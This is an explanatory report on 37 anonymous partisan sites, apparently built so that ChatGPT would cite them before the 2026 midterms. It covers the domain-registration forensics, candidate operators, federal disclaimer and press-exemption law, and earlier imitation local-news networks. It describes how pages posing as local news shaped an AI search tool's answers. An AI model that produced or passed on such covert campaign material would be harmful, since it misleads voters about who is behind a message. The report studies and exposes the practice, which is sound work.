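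All 37 sites had an llms.txt file, so its presence cannot explain why ChatGPT cited the network for 19 questions and not for the other 18. If the ten opinion sites belong to the 37, the comparison is stronger, because they had the file too but do not appear among the cited sites. The file could still have given every site a small boost, which this comparison would not detect.

The Wolverine State Report's perfect record on Michigan council candidates seems to support the thin coverage explanation. But the questions, offices and sites all differed from those in the House races, and nobody has counted the independent pages available for each race.

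To tell whether the sites were cited for their technical features or because few other pages covered the races, researchers would need to compare pages of the same age and with the same text, some with the features and some without, in races with little independent coverage and races with a lot. If thin coverage explained the citations, both kinds of page would be cited equally often, and less often as the number of competing pages rose. If the features explained them, pages with the features would be cited more often in both kinds of race. NPR had no pages without the features for comparison, so its results fit either explanation.

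The test would also have to be much larger than NPR's. If ChatGPT cited plain pages in 35% of its answers and pages with the features in 50%, researchers would need about 170 independent questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could also record the pages that each search returned, as Chen and Koudas did. For the 18 answers that did not cite the network, that record would show whether ChatGPT's search missed the sites or returned them and ChatGPT cited other pages.

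## What is known about who ran the sites

Smith (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* on 1 November that the people running the network had not been identified, and no later report appears to name them. The evidence that the 37 sites have a common origin is much stronger than the evidence about who ran them.

### Eight minutes on 15 September

All 37 sites date from 15 September, seven weeks before the election, and Bot Mutiny reports that all but one were registered within eight minutes. VisionHeight found this in registry and certificate data. Andreas Sjöstedt, who helped found the forensics company Erebus and had no part in VisionHeight's work, found the same.

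A registry keeps the master list of web addresses, or domains, with a given ending, such as .com. Its public record for each domain usually gives the time of registration to the second and the name of the registrar, the company that sold the domain. A website also needs a digital certificate before a browser can open an encrypted connection to it, and the organizations that issue certificates enter them in logs that anyone can search. These logs show roughly when the buyer of a domain prepared a website for it.

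Two political sites created on the same day could easily have unrelated owners, so a shared date would not mean much on its own. TechRadar's *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point had counted more than 5,000 new election-themed websites since January. Check Point's report was out by 1 June, when PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) covered it, so about 33 of these sites appeared per day on average.

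Thirty-six of the network's sites were registered within eight minutes, an average of at least one every 13 seconds or so, which suggests a bulk order or a script. At the usual rate of 33 new election-themed sites a day, about 0.2 would appear in eight minutes, and even ten times that rate would produce fewer than two. The comparison is rough, because a name like the Kalamazoo Beacon might not count as election-themed, but no plausible correction would explain so large a difference.

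VisionHeight may have used the registration times to find some of the sites, in which case the matching times would partly reflect how the firm searched. This possibility matters less because the sites also link to one another, repeat the same sentences about different candidates, and all have an llms.txt file. Sjöstedt agreed with VisionHeight after consulting the same kinds of public record, which makes a mistake by the firm unlikely but doesn't add a new kind of evidence.

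### What the records leave out

The public record of a domain usually omits the buyer's name. Registrars routinely withhold personal details, and many buyers use a privacy service, which puts its own contact details in the record. The most common type of website security certificate confirms only that the applicant controlled the domain and doesn't name an owner either.

Certificates can sometimes link a site to others run by the same person. One certificate can cover several domains, and it lists them all. OffSeq's *Using SSL Certificates and Graph Theory to Uncover Threat Actors* describes a method from the security company Infoblox that relies on this. Researchers treat each domain as a point, connect domains whose certificates share features, and look for clusters. If one of the 37 sites shared a certificate with an older site whose owner is known, that would be a strong lead. Bot Mutiny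 reports only the dates, not whether anyone found such an overlap.

People registering domains can make this kind of analysis harder. DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part IV* describes a campaign that, during 2025, used privacy services more and went from three registrars to eight. Whoever registered 36 domains in eight minutes either did not expect anyone to compare the registration times or did not mind. This is consistent with an amateur, or with a professional who wanted to hide a name but did not care about hiding the connection between the sites.

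The records also don't show whether the buyer of the domains was acting for someone else. A web company could have registered all 37 in one order for one or more clients. It is therefore close to certain that a single operator ran the sites, but only likely that they had a single sponsor.

### Whether AI wrote the articles

VisionHeight suggests that the operator used AI, an inference from the volume of articles, which appeared in batches in September and October. Bot Mutiny mentions no direct evidence, such as a chatbot's instructions left in the text by accident.

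The amount of text on the 37 sites does not show how many people the operator employed. VisionHeight had counted 460 pages by 15 October, a month after the sites went up, or about 15 a day. A few writers could produce that many short pages without AI, and a template that swaps in a new name and issue would explain why one sentence appears hundreds of times. AI would make the work much cheaper and allow one person to do it. Interlochen Public Radio's *Fake News* (2026) covers Prism, the Michigan site with the invented flood rescue, which publishes under the bylines of nearly 40 journalists who are not human.

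### Denials and silence

NPR asked several of the people and groups who stood to gain from the sites. Bot Mutiny gives these responses:

| Person or group | Response to NPR |
|---|---|
| JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted | Said she was not behind the websites and does not know who is |
| Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's committee for House races | Denied involvement in a phone call |
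| Sean McCann, the candidate in Michigan's 4th District | Did not respond |
| American Bridge 21st Century, Tomorrow Together and House Majority PAC, all Democratic super PACs | Did not respond |

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. None of these three responded, but that isn't evidence that any of them was involved. Campaigns and political groups ignore many requests for comment, especially in the last days before an election, and NPR appears to have contacted these three because they support Democrats.

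The two denials deserve some weight, because a false one would be embarrassing if records later contradicted it. But Mendoza spoke only for herself, and the committee's denial does not cover outside groups or consultants who work for Democrats. Both denials could also be truthful even if a supporter set up the sites, since a supporter would not need to tell a candidate.

### Who might have run the network

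A political group allied with the Democrats is an obvious possibility because there are precedents. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reported that writers for a Washington media operation run by prominent Democratic operatives were behind at least 51 locally branded sites in midterm battleground states. Axios' *Dark money news outlets outpacing local daily newspapers* (2024) describes a more open example, the left-leaning American Independent, which supports its websites through a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can take part in politics.

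If a group of this kind ran the network, the candidates on the sites should match its priorities. The smaller offices are more useful for testing this than the ten House races, which would fit any national Democratic group because they all concentrate on competitive seats. A super PAC devoted to the House would have no obvious reason to promote judges or five candidates for city council in Michigan, but a group that endorses candidates at every level might. Anyone could compare the full list of candidates on the sites with the groups' published endorsements, and a close match on obscure local races would be hard to explain by chance.

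A consultant or vendor would have had the right skills, and perhaps a commercial reason to cover so many types of office. It might have built the network for a client, or as a trial to show future clients. Political consultants were already studying AI search. Gehrke's *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* presents research by the consulting firm GPS Impact on AI search in February and early March 2026. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that found chatbots repeatedly cited the issues pages of Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, because they were detailed and clearly labeled. The same study found that Republicans had an advantage in how chatbots presented their economic message, which would give a Democratic consultant a reason to publish pages about housing, taxes and affordability.

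However, the techniques were publicly known. *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*, an article in Campaigns & Elections, described asking Google's AI about the health care plans of Jack Ciattarelli, a Republican candidate in New Jersey. The answer cited none of his own pages and drew partly on Planned Parenthood and a labor federation, both of which had endorsed his opponent. The article blamed a lack of structured data, clear question-and-answer formatting and fresh, quotable updates. The network's sites had something close to all three, but anyone who read the trade press could have used the same techniques.

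If a vendor ran the sites, they would probably share tracking codes or page templates with its clients' sites. The vendor would also have a reason to use the results in a sales pitch, although the publicity may have removed that reason. Bot Mutiny reports nothing about codes or templates on other sites, so the vendor explanation remains untested.

A lone activist could have afforded the network. At the common price of $10 to $15 a year each, 37 domains would have cost about $370 to $560 a year, and AI could have written the text. The Ballot Brief was one man's work. Some people on the left were making the case for this kind of publishing. Robinson argues in *The Next Information War Is Already Here* that when "our side" has no clear answer that crawlers can find, AI systems will build their answers from whatever else exists. Nothing reported connects Robinson, or any of the firms and researchers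 mentioned here, with the network.

If one person ran the sites, they should be cheap and somewhat careless, and the choice of local races should reflect that person's interests or home area. The repetitive text and hurried registration fit this explanation. The range of races is a little harder to explain, since one person would have had to research candidates and judgeships in as many as 14 states, but AI could have done much of that too.

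An opponent might instead have built the sites so that journalists would find them and blame Democrats. That opponent would want the sites to be easy to connect, which they were, but buying domains in bulk is also the quickest way to get them. The opponent would probably also have included false or extreme claims to make the scandal worse, but Bot Mutiny mentions none. Until someone exposed the sites, they would have been promoting the opponent's rivals. This is the least likely domestic explanation, though it would be more plausible if an anonymous tip had led VisionHeight to the network. Bot Mutiny does not say how the firm found it.

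The eight-minute purchase does not show that the operator was American. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes a Russian network of at least 300 sites created that year, whose operators typically register domains in batches and publish large amounts of AI-generated text. But those articles carry pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian themes, and Axios noted in 2024 that pro-Kremlin sites posing as American local news tend to lean conservative. Nobody has reported such themes on the 37 sites, and a foreign government would gain little from influencing a Michigan city council race. Without more evidence, there is no good reason to favor a foreign operator over a domestic one.

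An allied group, a consultant or an activist could plausibly have run the sites, and the public evidence does not make any one of them much more likely than the others. These possibilities overlap, since a group could have hired a consultant, or a consultant could have acted alone out of conviction.

### Records that would identify the operator

Private companies hold most of the records that could settle the question:

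| Record | Who holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer account for the domains | Registrar | Buyer's name, email address and method of payment |
| Hosting account and access logs | Hosting company | Who paid for the servers, and the internet addresses from which someone uploaded the articles |
| Tracking codes, server addresses and shared certificates | Mostly public | Other websites under the same control |
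| AI account, if the operator used one | AI company | Account holder and the instructions behind the articles |
| Invoices, contracts and any campaign finance reports | Operator, sponsor or election authorities | Who paid for the work |

Public technical records are the easiest place to start looking for who ran the sites. The Tow Center linked sites attacking the governor of Illinois to a larger conservative network partly because they used the same server, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pink slime network gets $1.6m election boost from PACs*. A match like this would identify related sites but not necessarily a person. To get the customer's name from the registrar or hosting company, an investigator would normally need a subpoena or other legal order, and even then might find only an alias and a prepaid card.

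Investigators of other covert operations often have more evidence. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) combined website forensics with social media analysis to study 45 campaigns. The age, contacts or earlier posts of accounts that promote a website can reveal who operates it. Sites meant for chatbots do not need such accounts, and Bot Mutiny mentions no social media campaign for the network, so this evidence may not exist.

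An AI company could have records that nobody else has. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an influence operation, apparently centered on a body called the International Burke Institute, that the company traced through the operators' use of its models. If the network's operator wrote the articles with ChatGPT, OpenAI might be able to find the account by searching for the repeated sentences. OpenAI would have no such record if the operator used another company's model or ran one on a private computer.

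Only financial records could reliably distinguish the operator from a sponsor. Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million on the Metric Media* used financial disclosures to show who had paid an earlier network. Similar disclosures will exist for the 37 sites only if the operator or sponsor was required to file them and did so. An activist who spent a few hundred dollars might leave no record beyond a credit card statement.

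Public registry records will also show whether the owners renew the domains, which would be further evidence of who ran the sites. Buyers normally register a domain for at least a year, so the first of these registrations could expire on 15 September 2027. An activist or a group interested only in the 2026 election could let them lapse, while a vendor that hoped to sell the method again, or a group planning for 2028, would have more reason to renew.

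## The case that the sites were hidden political advertising, and what the law requires

Renée DiResta, who researches online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that it makes sense for political campaigns and their supporters to shape a message for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deception. Bot Mutiny quotes her as calling disclosure of the funding "obviously the ethical thing to do here". She said the operator should at least have indicated that the sites were "a linked effort".

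This objection is about the source of the message and would hold even if every sentence on the sites were true. Voters discount a campaign's praise for its candidate because the campaign would offer it whatever the facts, and they give more weight to a reporter who has no stake in the result. When a campaign message looks like reporting, voters trust it more than they should. Disclosing the source would also have taken only one line on each site.

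The argument has three premises: the sites present themselves as news, they hide a common source, and a chatbot's summary removes cues a reader might have used. The evidence for the third premise is much weaker than for the other two.

### How well the argument fits the network

The first premise clearly fits the ten sites posing as local news, such as the Kalamazoo Beacon. It does not fit the whole network, because most of the 37 sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records. A defender could say that readers of those openly partisan sites know what they are reading and can check the claims.

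But ChatGPT rarely cited the openly partisan sites. Of the 19 answers that cited the network, 17 linked to a site posing as local news. The links to voting records let a reader check how Sean McCann voted in the state legislature or how a member of Congress voted, but the reader still can't tell who chose those votes and left out others. "Deception" is too strong a word for the openly partisan sites, and the remaining complaint about them is that they did not name their backers.

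The second premise is well supported, since it took registry and certificate data to establish that the sites almost certainly had a single operator. A voter who saw a candidate praised in a news story on one site and in an opinion article on another would reasonably have counted two sources. The sites' links to one another would not necessarily have corrected that impression, because a link usually suggests that one publication found the other worth citing. The operator may have had an innocent reason to stay anonymous, such as fear of harassment. DiResta's smaller demand would still permit anonymity, because a site can state that it belongs to a group of 37 without naming anyone.

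As for the third premise, a visitor to the Beacon could have noticed that every headline was about McCann, but someone who asked ChatGPT about the district saw a ranking of candidates and a link. ChatGPT's users could also miss a banner declaring a site's politics, so disclosure on the page gives them limited protection. However, a chatbot can add cues, for example by calling a source partisan. Bot Mutiny does not report whether ChatGPT did so in any of the 19 answers, and NPR did not test how users judged the links.

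If the premise is right, it also limits what DiResta's remedy could achieve. A notice at the foot of the Beacon's pages would inform people who clicked the link, but it would help everyone else only if ChatGPT read it and then mentioned it or chose another source. The notice would have to be in the visible text, because ChatGPT may never receive text that appears only in a page's code.

### Which online messages need a disclaimer

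Federal law does not ask whether a website misleads people about being a newspaper. What matters is who paid for a message, where it appeared and what it urged people to do. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), a six-member agency, writes and enforces the detailed rules for federal elections. Its disclaimer rule, which the government's online code of regulations publishes as eCFR's *Communications; advertising; disclaimers*, covers:

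- "public communications" by a political committee, its mass emails, and all its websites that are open to the public;
- public communications by anyone that expressly advocate the election or defeat of an identified candidate;
- public communications by anyone that ask for contributions;
- "electioneering communications", which eCFR's *Electioneering communication* limits to broadcast, cable and satellite.

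Whether anyone other than a political committee must put a disclaimer on a website therefore depends on the definition of "public communication". eCFR's *Public communication* includes television, newspapers, billboards, mass mailings and other political advertising to the general public. It excludes internet messages unless someone has paid to place or promote them on another person's website, device, app or advertising platform. Promotion counts only if the payment goes to the site or platform where the message becomes more prominent.

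The operator published on its own domains, which it paid to register and host. Any fee for answer engine optimization would have gone to a consultant. Bot Mutiny mentions no payment to OpenAI, so ChatGPT's links to the sites were free, as far as anyone knows, and free links are not public communications. If the operator had paid OpenAI to show ChatGPT users an ad urging them to vote for McCann, the ad would have needed a disclaimer. The same distinction applies in Google search between a paid result and a page that reaches the top without payment.

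In 2002 the commission excluded the whole internet from its definition, and in 2004 a federal court struck down that exclusion. FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) then extended the definition only to paid advertising on other people's websites. The commission reasoned that anyone who wants to reach the public through television or a newspaper must normally pay its owner each time, but posting on one's own site costs next to nothing. It compared a personal website to a soapbox in a public square. A website owner has to attract an audience, while an advertiser pays for access to one that someone else has built.

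A site written for ChatGPT fits the soapbox comparison poorly, because it can reach OpenAI's enormous audience without paying for access. Commenters on the 2006 rule also argued that websites are less intrusive than television, since people see a site only if they take steps to find it. But in NPR's test, the question was about a district, and ChatGPT picked the Beacon. The commission's reasons are weaker for this network than for a blog in 2006, but the wording of the rule treats the two alike.

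The statute may be broader than the rule. The U.S. Code's *Publication and distribution of statements and solicitations* requires a disclaimer when anyone pays for "communications expressly advocating the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate". The list of media that follows comes after a separate phrase about asking for contributions, and lawyers could argue over whether it also limits the words about advocacy. If it does not, a site that urges people to vote for someone might need a disclaimer even on its owner's own domain. But the commission, which would be the first to consider a complaint based on the broader reading, has read the requirement as applying to public advertising.

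Changing the rule to cover the network would be difficult. Issue One, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on political money, calls on Congress in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* (2026) to make digital ads follow the same rules as television ads. That would not affect these sites if "ad" still meant a paid placement. A rule for all websites that support a candidate would apply to the Beacon, but also to a retired teacher's blog. Most of the more than 800 comments the commission received before its 2006 decision favored little or no regulation of the internet. Lawmakers could protect the blogger by exempting anyone who spends less than a certain amount, but a network of cheap sites might also qualify.

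### When independent spending must be reported

Besides requiring disclaimers for readers, federal law requires some spenders to file reports with the commission, which publishes them. The reporting requirement does not depend on paid placement, so an organization could have to file a report about a website that needs no disclaimer.

The duty covers independent expenditures, which FEC guidance defines as spending on communications that expressly advocate a candidate's election or defeat. The spender must also have acted independently of the candidate. Express advocacy means words such as "vote for", or language that no reasonable person could read as anything but a call to elect or defeat a candidate. The opinion articles that urge people to vote for the ten House candidates almost certainly qualify. A Beacon story that only describes McCann's record probably doesn't. Hundreds of sentences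 across the network call a candidate "the stronger choice" for voters who care about some issue, and these are borderline.

A person or group that is not a political committee must report its independent expenditures once they pass $250 in a calendar year. The report must list each donor who gave more than $200 to further an independent expenditure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Campaign Finance Law* (2019). Until 20 days before an election, an organization must also file a report each time it spends at least $10,000. In the last 20 days, the threshold is $1,000 and the report is due within 24 hours.

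These amounts are large for a network like this one, though they would be small for a television campaign. At $10 to $15 per domain, registering the ten opinion sites would have cost $100 to $150. If an operator wrote the articles with a cheap AI subscription and paid no staff, it might have spent less than $250 on express advocacy. If it hired a consultant, it would have passed $250 almost immediately, and perhaps $10,000 too.

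### The press exemption

News organizations can be exempt from reporting spending that would otherwise count. Congress excluded the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials from its definition of an expenditure, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The commission's rules extend this press exemption to websites.

The FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022) explains how the commission applies the exemption. The commission first decides whether the organization is a "press entity", one that regularly produces news, commentary or editorials. It does not consider the organization's viewpoint, and an outlet can keep the exemption even if it tells readers whom to vote for. The commission then checks who owns the outlet and whether it was doing ordinary press work. It considers whether the material was publicly available and produced in the same way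 as the outlet's other work. The exemption "covers press activity, not campaign activity by a press entity".

The 2022 case was about Courier Newsroom, a company with a group of progressive state news sites. Americans for Public Trust, a watchdog group, had complained that Courier was not a real news outlet and that its sites posed as local newspapers to elect Democrats. The group attached to its complaint a draft memo by Courier's chief executive, Tara McGowan, which argued that Republicans were persuading voters more effectively with digital news content and proposed a Democratic response. Courier had also paid Facebook to show articles about Democratic candidates to people in the areas where those candidates were running.

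The FEC voted 6–0 to dismiss the allegations against Courier (*MUR #7789*). It found that Courier published many articles unrelated to elections, even just before the 2020 vote, and hired journalists from outlets such as *The New York Times*. Courier's majority owner was a political nonprofit, not a party, political committee or candidate. In Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022), the director of the group that had filed the complaint still describes Courier as a dark money group "masquerading as a news outlet".

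The commission had been at least as generous in two earlier opinions. In 2005 it accepted Fired Up! as a press entity. The company was planning several state websites with "unabashedly progressive" content. In 2008 the commission also accepted Melothé as a press entity, a planned internet television station whose programs would probably support only Democratic candidates.

The Beacon has a weaker claim than Courier did. Nobody has reported that it employed a journalist or published anything unrelated to McCann, and the network had existed for only seven weeks by election day, which is a short time to show regular production. But the Melothé opinion suggests that an outlet can qualify even if it covers only one party's campaigns. A site like the Wolverine State Report, which covered several candidates, would have a stronger claim than a site about one. The commission noted in the Courier case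 that it could choose to examine an outlet's electoral purpose, so a future decision might be stricter.

DiResta objects to political messages presented as news, but the commission's press exemption protects political messages from organizations that regularly produce news. A few stories about the school board or the county fair would have made the sites more convincing as news outlets, so they would have misled readers more and been easier to defend legally.

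Commissioners of both parties have been reluctant to decide who counts as press. Brendan Fischer of the Campaign Legal Center called the press exemption "the third rail of campaign finance" in an article excerpted in the center's *Newsroom or PAC?*. NPR benefited from the exemption in 2025, when the commission voted 4–0 to dismiss a complaint that it had campaigned for Kamala Harris, according to NOTUS's *FEC Unanimously Dismisses Conservative Complaint Against NPR*. The complainants then sued, and the FEC lists that case as active. Commission staff also recommended dismissing a complaint about *The Washington Post*'s paid promotion of its articles, Common Dreams reported. These were established newsrooms, so their cases offer little guidance on how the commission would treat a site with 16 stories.

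### Three possible operators

Since nobody knows who ran the sites, the most anyone can do is work out what the law would have required of each kind of operator:

| Operator | Disclaimer on the sites | Reports to the commission | Press exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political committee | Required on all its public websites | Regular reports of money received and spent | Not available |
| Nonprofit that is not a political committee | Probably not required | Required if it spent more than $250 on express advocacy, unless exempt | Possible, but doubtful for sites about one candidate |
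| Unpaid individual | Not required | Not required | Not needed |

If a political committee ran the network, it broke the disclaimer rule. Political committees include candidates' campaigns, party committees and super PACs. The rule covers all of their public websites, whether or not the sites urge people to vote for anyone, and requires a clear and conspicuous notice. If no candidate authorized the site, the notice must state that and give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or web address. NPR's trouble reaching the operator suggests that the sites carried no such notice.

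If a committee hired a consultant who registered the domains, its lawyers could dispute whether the sites belonged to the committee, but it would still have had to report the payment. Committees' payments to Metric Media, the conservative network that Columbia Journalism Review investigated, became public almost immediately, though under broad headings such as "media consulting" and "website". A payment for the 37 sites could be just as hard to recognize.

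A group can also be a political committee without having registered as one. It counts as one if it raises or spends more than $1,000 in a year to influence federal elections and federal campaigns are its major purpose. A group that existed only to run this network might meet both conditions. Up to 20 of the 37 sites promoted House candidates, but the others covered state and local offices as well, so the group's lawyers could argue that federal elections were not its major purpose.

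An established nonprofit advocacy group with other work would probably not be a political committee. In that case, its own websites would need no disclaimer under the commission's rule, even if they told people to vote for McCann. It would have to report the cost of the opinion articles if this passed $250, unless the press exemption applied. Its tax return might show a payment to whoever built the sites, but these returns become public one to two years later, possibly in late 2028. A consulting firm that built the network for itself would face similar disclaimer and reporting rules but would have no public tax return.

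The definition of a public communication also matters if the nonprofit worked with a candidate. When the commission wrote the 2006 rule, its test for "coordinated communications" covered only public communications. Some commenters objected that a corporation or union could therefore help a candidate online in ways the law would restrict elsewhere. A supportive website that a group built at a candidate's request might not have counted as a coordinated communication. Nobody has shown that any candidate asked for these sites.

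An unpaid individual running the sites would have had the fewest obligations. According to the FEC's *Internet communications and activity* (2006), unpaid individuals, or groups of them, may try to influence federal elections online "without restriction". They can create and host websites, pay a nominal fee to use one, and act with a campaign's knowledge. None of this counts as a contribution or expenditure, so a group of volunteers does not become a political committee by spending more than $1,000 on it.

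The internet exemption does not depend on how many sites someone runs, though the commission probably did not have 37 simultaneous websites in mind. The exemption would not protect someone whom a campaign or group had paid to do the work. It is also unsettled how far the exemption extends. In a separate statement on the Courier case, one FEC commissioner wrote that Courier's activity might fall under it too, although the commission had not considered the question. If that view prevailed, a nonprofit might also be exempt from the reporting rules.

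These rules apply to federal elections. The network also promoted judges, secretaries of state and city council candidates, and state campaign finance laws govern messages about them, so an operator could have complied with federal law and still broken a state's. Michigan's law applies to the five council candidates there, for example, and VisionHeight traced the network to at least 14 states. In each state, the need for a disclaimer would depend on whether the law covers a person's own website or only paid advertising, and whether it exempts individuals or small sums.

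### Whether the commission could have acted

The commission could not have penalized anyone in autumn 2026 because it had only two members, both Democrats, and it needs four to open an investigation or approve a penalty. It had been short of four since the end of April 2025, the longest such gap in its history, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*.

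The law remained in force. Garrett (2025), a specialist at the Congressional Research Service, notes that the commission can enforce it once it has enough members again, and that the Justice Department could bring criminal cases in the meantime. Commission staff kept publishing financial reports and flagging missing information, but they could not fully update their guidance. FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers* said that it did not yet reflect a June 2026 Supreme Court decision on party spending.

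The Senate was due to vote on 7 December on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, who would bring the commission to four members. A Senate committee had approved them on party lines six days earlier, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). All four members would have to agree before the commission could act. It would start with a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of which are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. If a violation began when the operator set up the sites, the limit would fall in autumn 2031 or a little later.

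A fully staffed commission would also have been too slow to help voters. The commission took more than 18 months to dismiss the Courier complaint, from September 2020 to March 2022, and the 37 sites were only seven weeks old on election day. Someone who files a complaint can sue the commission for delay, as Senate Majority PAC, a super PAC, did in 2026. The commission responded in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that it did not have enough members for a quorum.

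Bot Mutiny mentions no complaint about the network, and none appears to have surfaced since. The operator's anonymity makes it harder to file one, because whether the operator broke the law depends largely on whether it was a political committee, which a complainant would not know. Someone could also have filed a complaint without the public knowing. The commission releases its files after it closes a case, so the public might not learn of a complaint for a year or more unless the person who filed it announced it.

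## The case that this was ordinary campaigning in a new place

Patrick Warren of Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub pointed out to NPR that advertisers have long disguised their messages. Bot Mutiny quotes him saying, "There's nothing new under the sun." Warren was not defending the practice, and Clemson itself exposes such operations. Its 2024 report *Digital Yard Signs* revealed a network of at least 686 automated social media accounts that had posted more than 130,000 times, partly about American elections.

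The same history could be used to defend the 37 sites. Voters now ask chatbots about candidates, so campaigns have to supply pages for chatbots to read, just as they once learned to buy television time. Supporters of both parties have published advertising in the form of local news for more than a decade. Whoever ran the network combined these practices, and nobody has reported a false statement on the sites. By this reasoning, the operator did what campaigns and their allies always do, and it is unfair to single out the network.

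Most of the facts in this defense are correct. But when campaigns openly try to influence chatbots' answers, voters can find out who is behind the effort.

### What campaigns do openly

About six months before the election, NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists and found that most operatives in both parties had done little about chatbots. "Nobody has written that playbook yet," said Pat Dennis, president of American Bridge 21st Century. His group was an exception, having begun in 2025 to publish the damaging material it collects about Republican candidates in a form that chatbots could easily search. American Bridge is one of the three super PACs that did not respond to NPR, but its open work with chatbots is not evidence that it ran the sites. A spokesperson for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee told NOTUS that campaigns ignoring chatbots could fall behind.

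In June, Run for Something Action, a progressive group that recruits young candidates, began selling CampSight, a tool that tracks chatbots' answers about a campaign and recommends changes to the campaign's website. The group tells campaigns that answer engine optimization "is voter contact" and not advertising.

One early user was Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running in a primary for Missouri's legislature. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Straits Times, reports that a chatbot had recommended his opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, the chatbot favored him. The article describes only one recommendation before the change and one after, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

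Another candidate, described in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), was running for the board that oversees public transit around Denver. Chatbots seemed to have no information about the office, so he arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents to get the race listed there. His case supports the best part of the defense, which is that when hardly anyone covers a race, the candidates and their supporters may be the only people with a reason to publish anything about it. But he used a site that voters already knew and helped his opponents appear there too.

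Mike Gehrke's study of the Texas Senate primaries gives a better idea of how much a campaign can achieve openly. His firm, GPS Impact, recorded the sources in AI search answers between 3 February and 3 March 2026. Gehrke reports these shares for sources that the candidates controlled, including their official government pages and video channels:

| Candidate | Share of all sources about the candidate | Share on questions about issues |
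|---|---|---|
| James Talarico, Democrat | At most 13% | Lower still |
| Jasmine Crockett, Democrat | About 15% | Nearly 30% |
| John Cornyn, Republican | About 20% | About 33% |
| Ken Paxton, Republican | About 19% | About 24% |

Gehrke attributes the differences partly to website design. Much of Talarico's material on issues loaded through JavaScript, which is harder for AI systems to read, while Cornyn's site had structured issue pages. Paxton's campaign site had little on issues and contained placeholder text in its code, but his official pages supplied much of the missing information. The study has no control group, and a consulting firm has an interest in showing that website design matters.

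Gehrke also estimates that a campaign's pages would appear about 72,000 more times in a month if its share of citations rose by ten percentage points. People made about 1.2 million searches related to the primaries in a month, and AI answers appeared in about 60% of them (1.2 million × 0.6 × 0.1 = 72,000). This is a rough measure of exposure, but it explains why consultants are interested.

Even Cornyn controlled only a third of the citations on issues. Other common sources included news organizations such as the *Texas Tribune*, Houston Public Media and Politico. The study NOTUS described, of chatbots and Senator Jon Ossoff's website, also found that chatbots mostly cite news coverage. A campaign that improves its own website is therefore competing for a minority of the citations. To get more of the rest, it can persuade reporters to cover it, or someone can publish campaign material that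 looks like news.

Some candidates do better with pages they openly control. In the 2025 race for governor of New Jersey, GPS Impact scored Republican Jack Ciattarelli's website at 74 for readiness for AI search and Democrat Mikie Sherrill's at 66. Yet about half of the citations in Google's AI answers about Sherrill went to pages she controlled, largely because she also had an official congressional website and a YouTube channel, Gehrke wrote in Campaigns & Elections. A first-time candidate for city council has no such pages and may be more tempted to invent an outlet.

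Consultants were also proposing to publish on about the same scale as the network. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters report from 26 October, describes a presentation that the firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and material on Reddit. It would then keep changing the content until chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. Reuters does not report that the campaign accepted. VisionHeight counted 460 pages across the whole network, so publishing hundreds of repetitive pages does not by itself distinguish the operator from an ordinary consultant with an ambitious plan.

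### Partisan local news before chatbots

Campaigns have imitated local news for even longer. For the 2014 midterms, the National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect Republicans to the House, set up about two dozen sites with names like "Central Valley Update" to attack Democrats. Time's *The NRCC has released a line of websites to attack Democrats* quotes a spokesperson defending them as "a new and effective way to disseminate information". Columbia Journalism Review reported at the time that the committee also bought local Google search ads, so that one of the sites could be the first thing people saw when they searched for a Democrat's name. These ads reached people who were already looking up a candidate, as ChatGPT's citations of the network did 12 years later.

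Later networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Size | Known spending | How journalists or researchers traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric Media, conservative | Nearly 1,300 sites | More than $14 million in 2021 and 2022 | Campaign finance records and nonprofits' tax returns |
| Local Report Inc., aligned with Democrats | At least 51 sites in 2022 | No public total | The writers behind the articles |
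| California Courier, conservative | One site, with possible sister sites | More than $80,000 on Meta ads since 2021 | Meta's ad library, writers' profiles and matching posts |
| One Nation, aligned with Republicans | At least six sites in 2026 | $198,900 to $274,640 on Meta ads | Payment notices on the ads |

Metric Media had about 35 times as many sites as the network that ChatGPT cited. It received $14 million from four political action committees and four nonprofits, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024). Groups backed by the shipping magnate Richard Uihlein paid $7.5 million of that, and a committee funded by the technology investor Peter Thiel paid $240,000.

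The total is a poor measure of the cost of imitation news, however, because it includes robocalls, text messages and consulting. It also includes nearly $5 million from the Metric Media Foundation, which is part of the same group of organizations, though that money may originally have come from outside donors.

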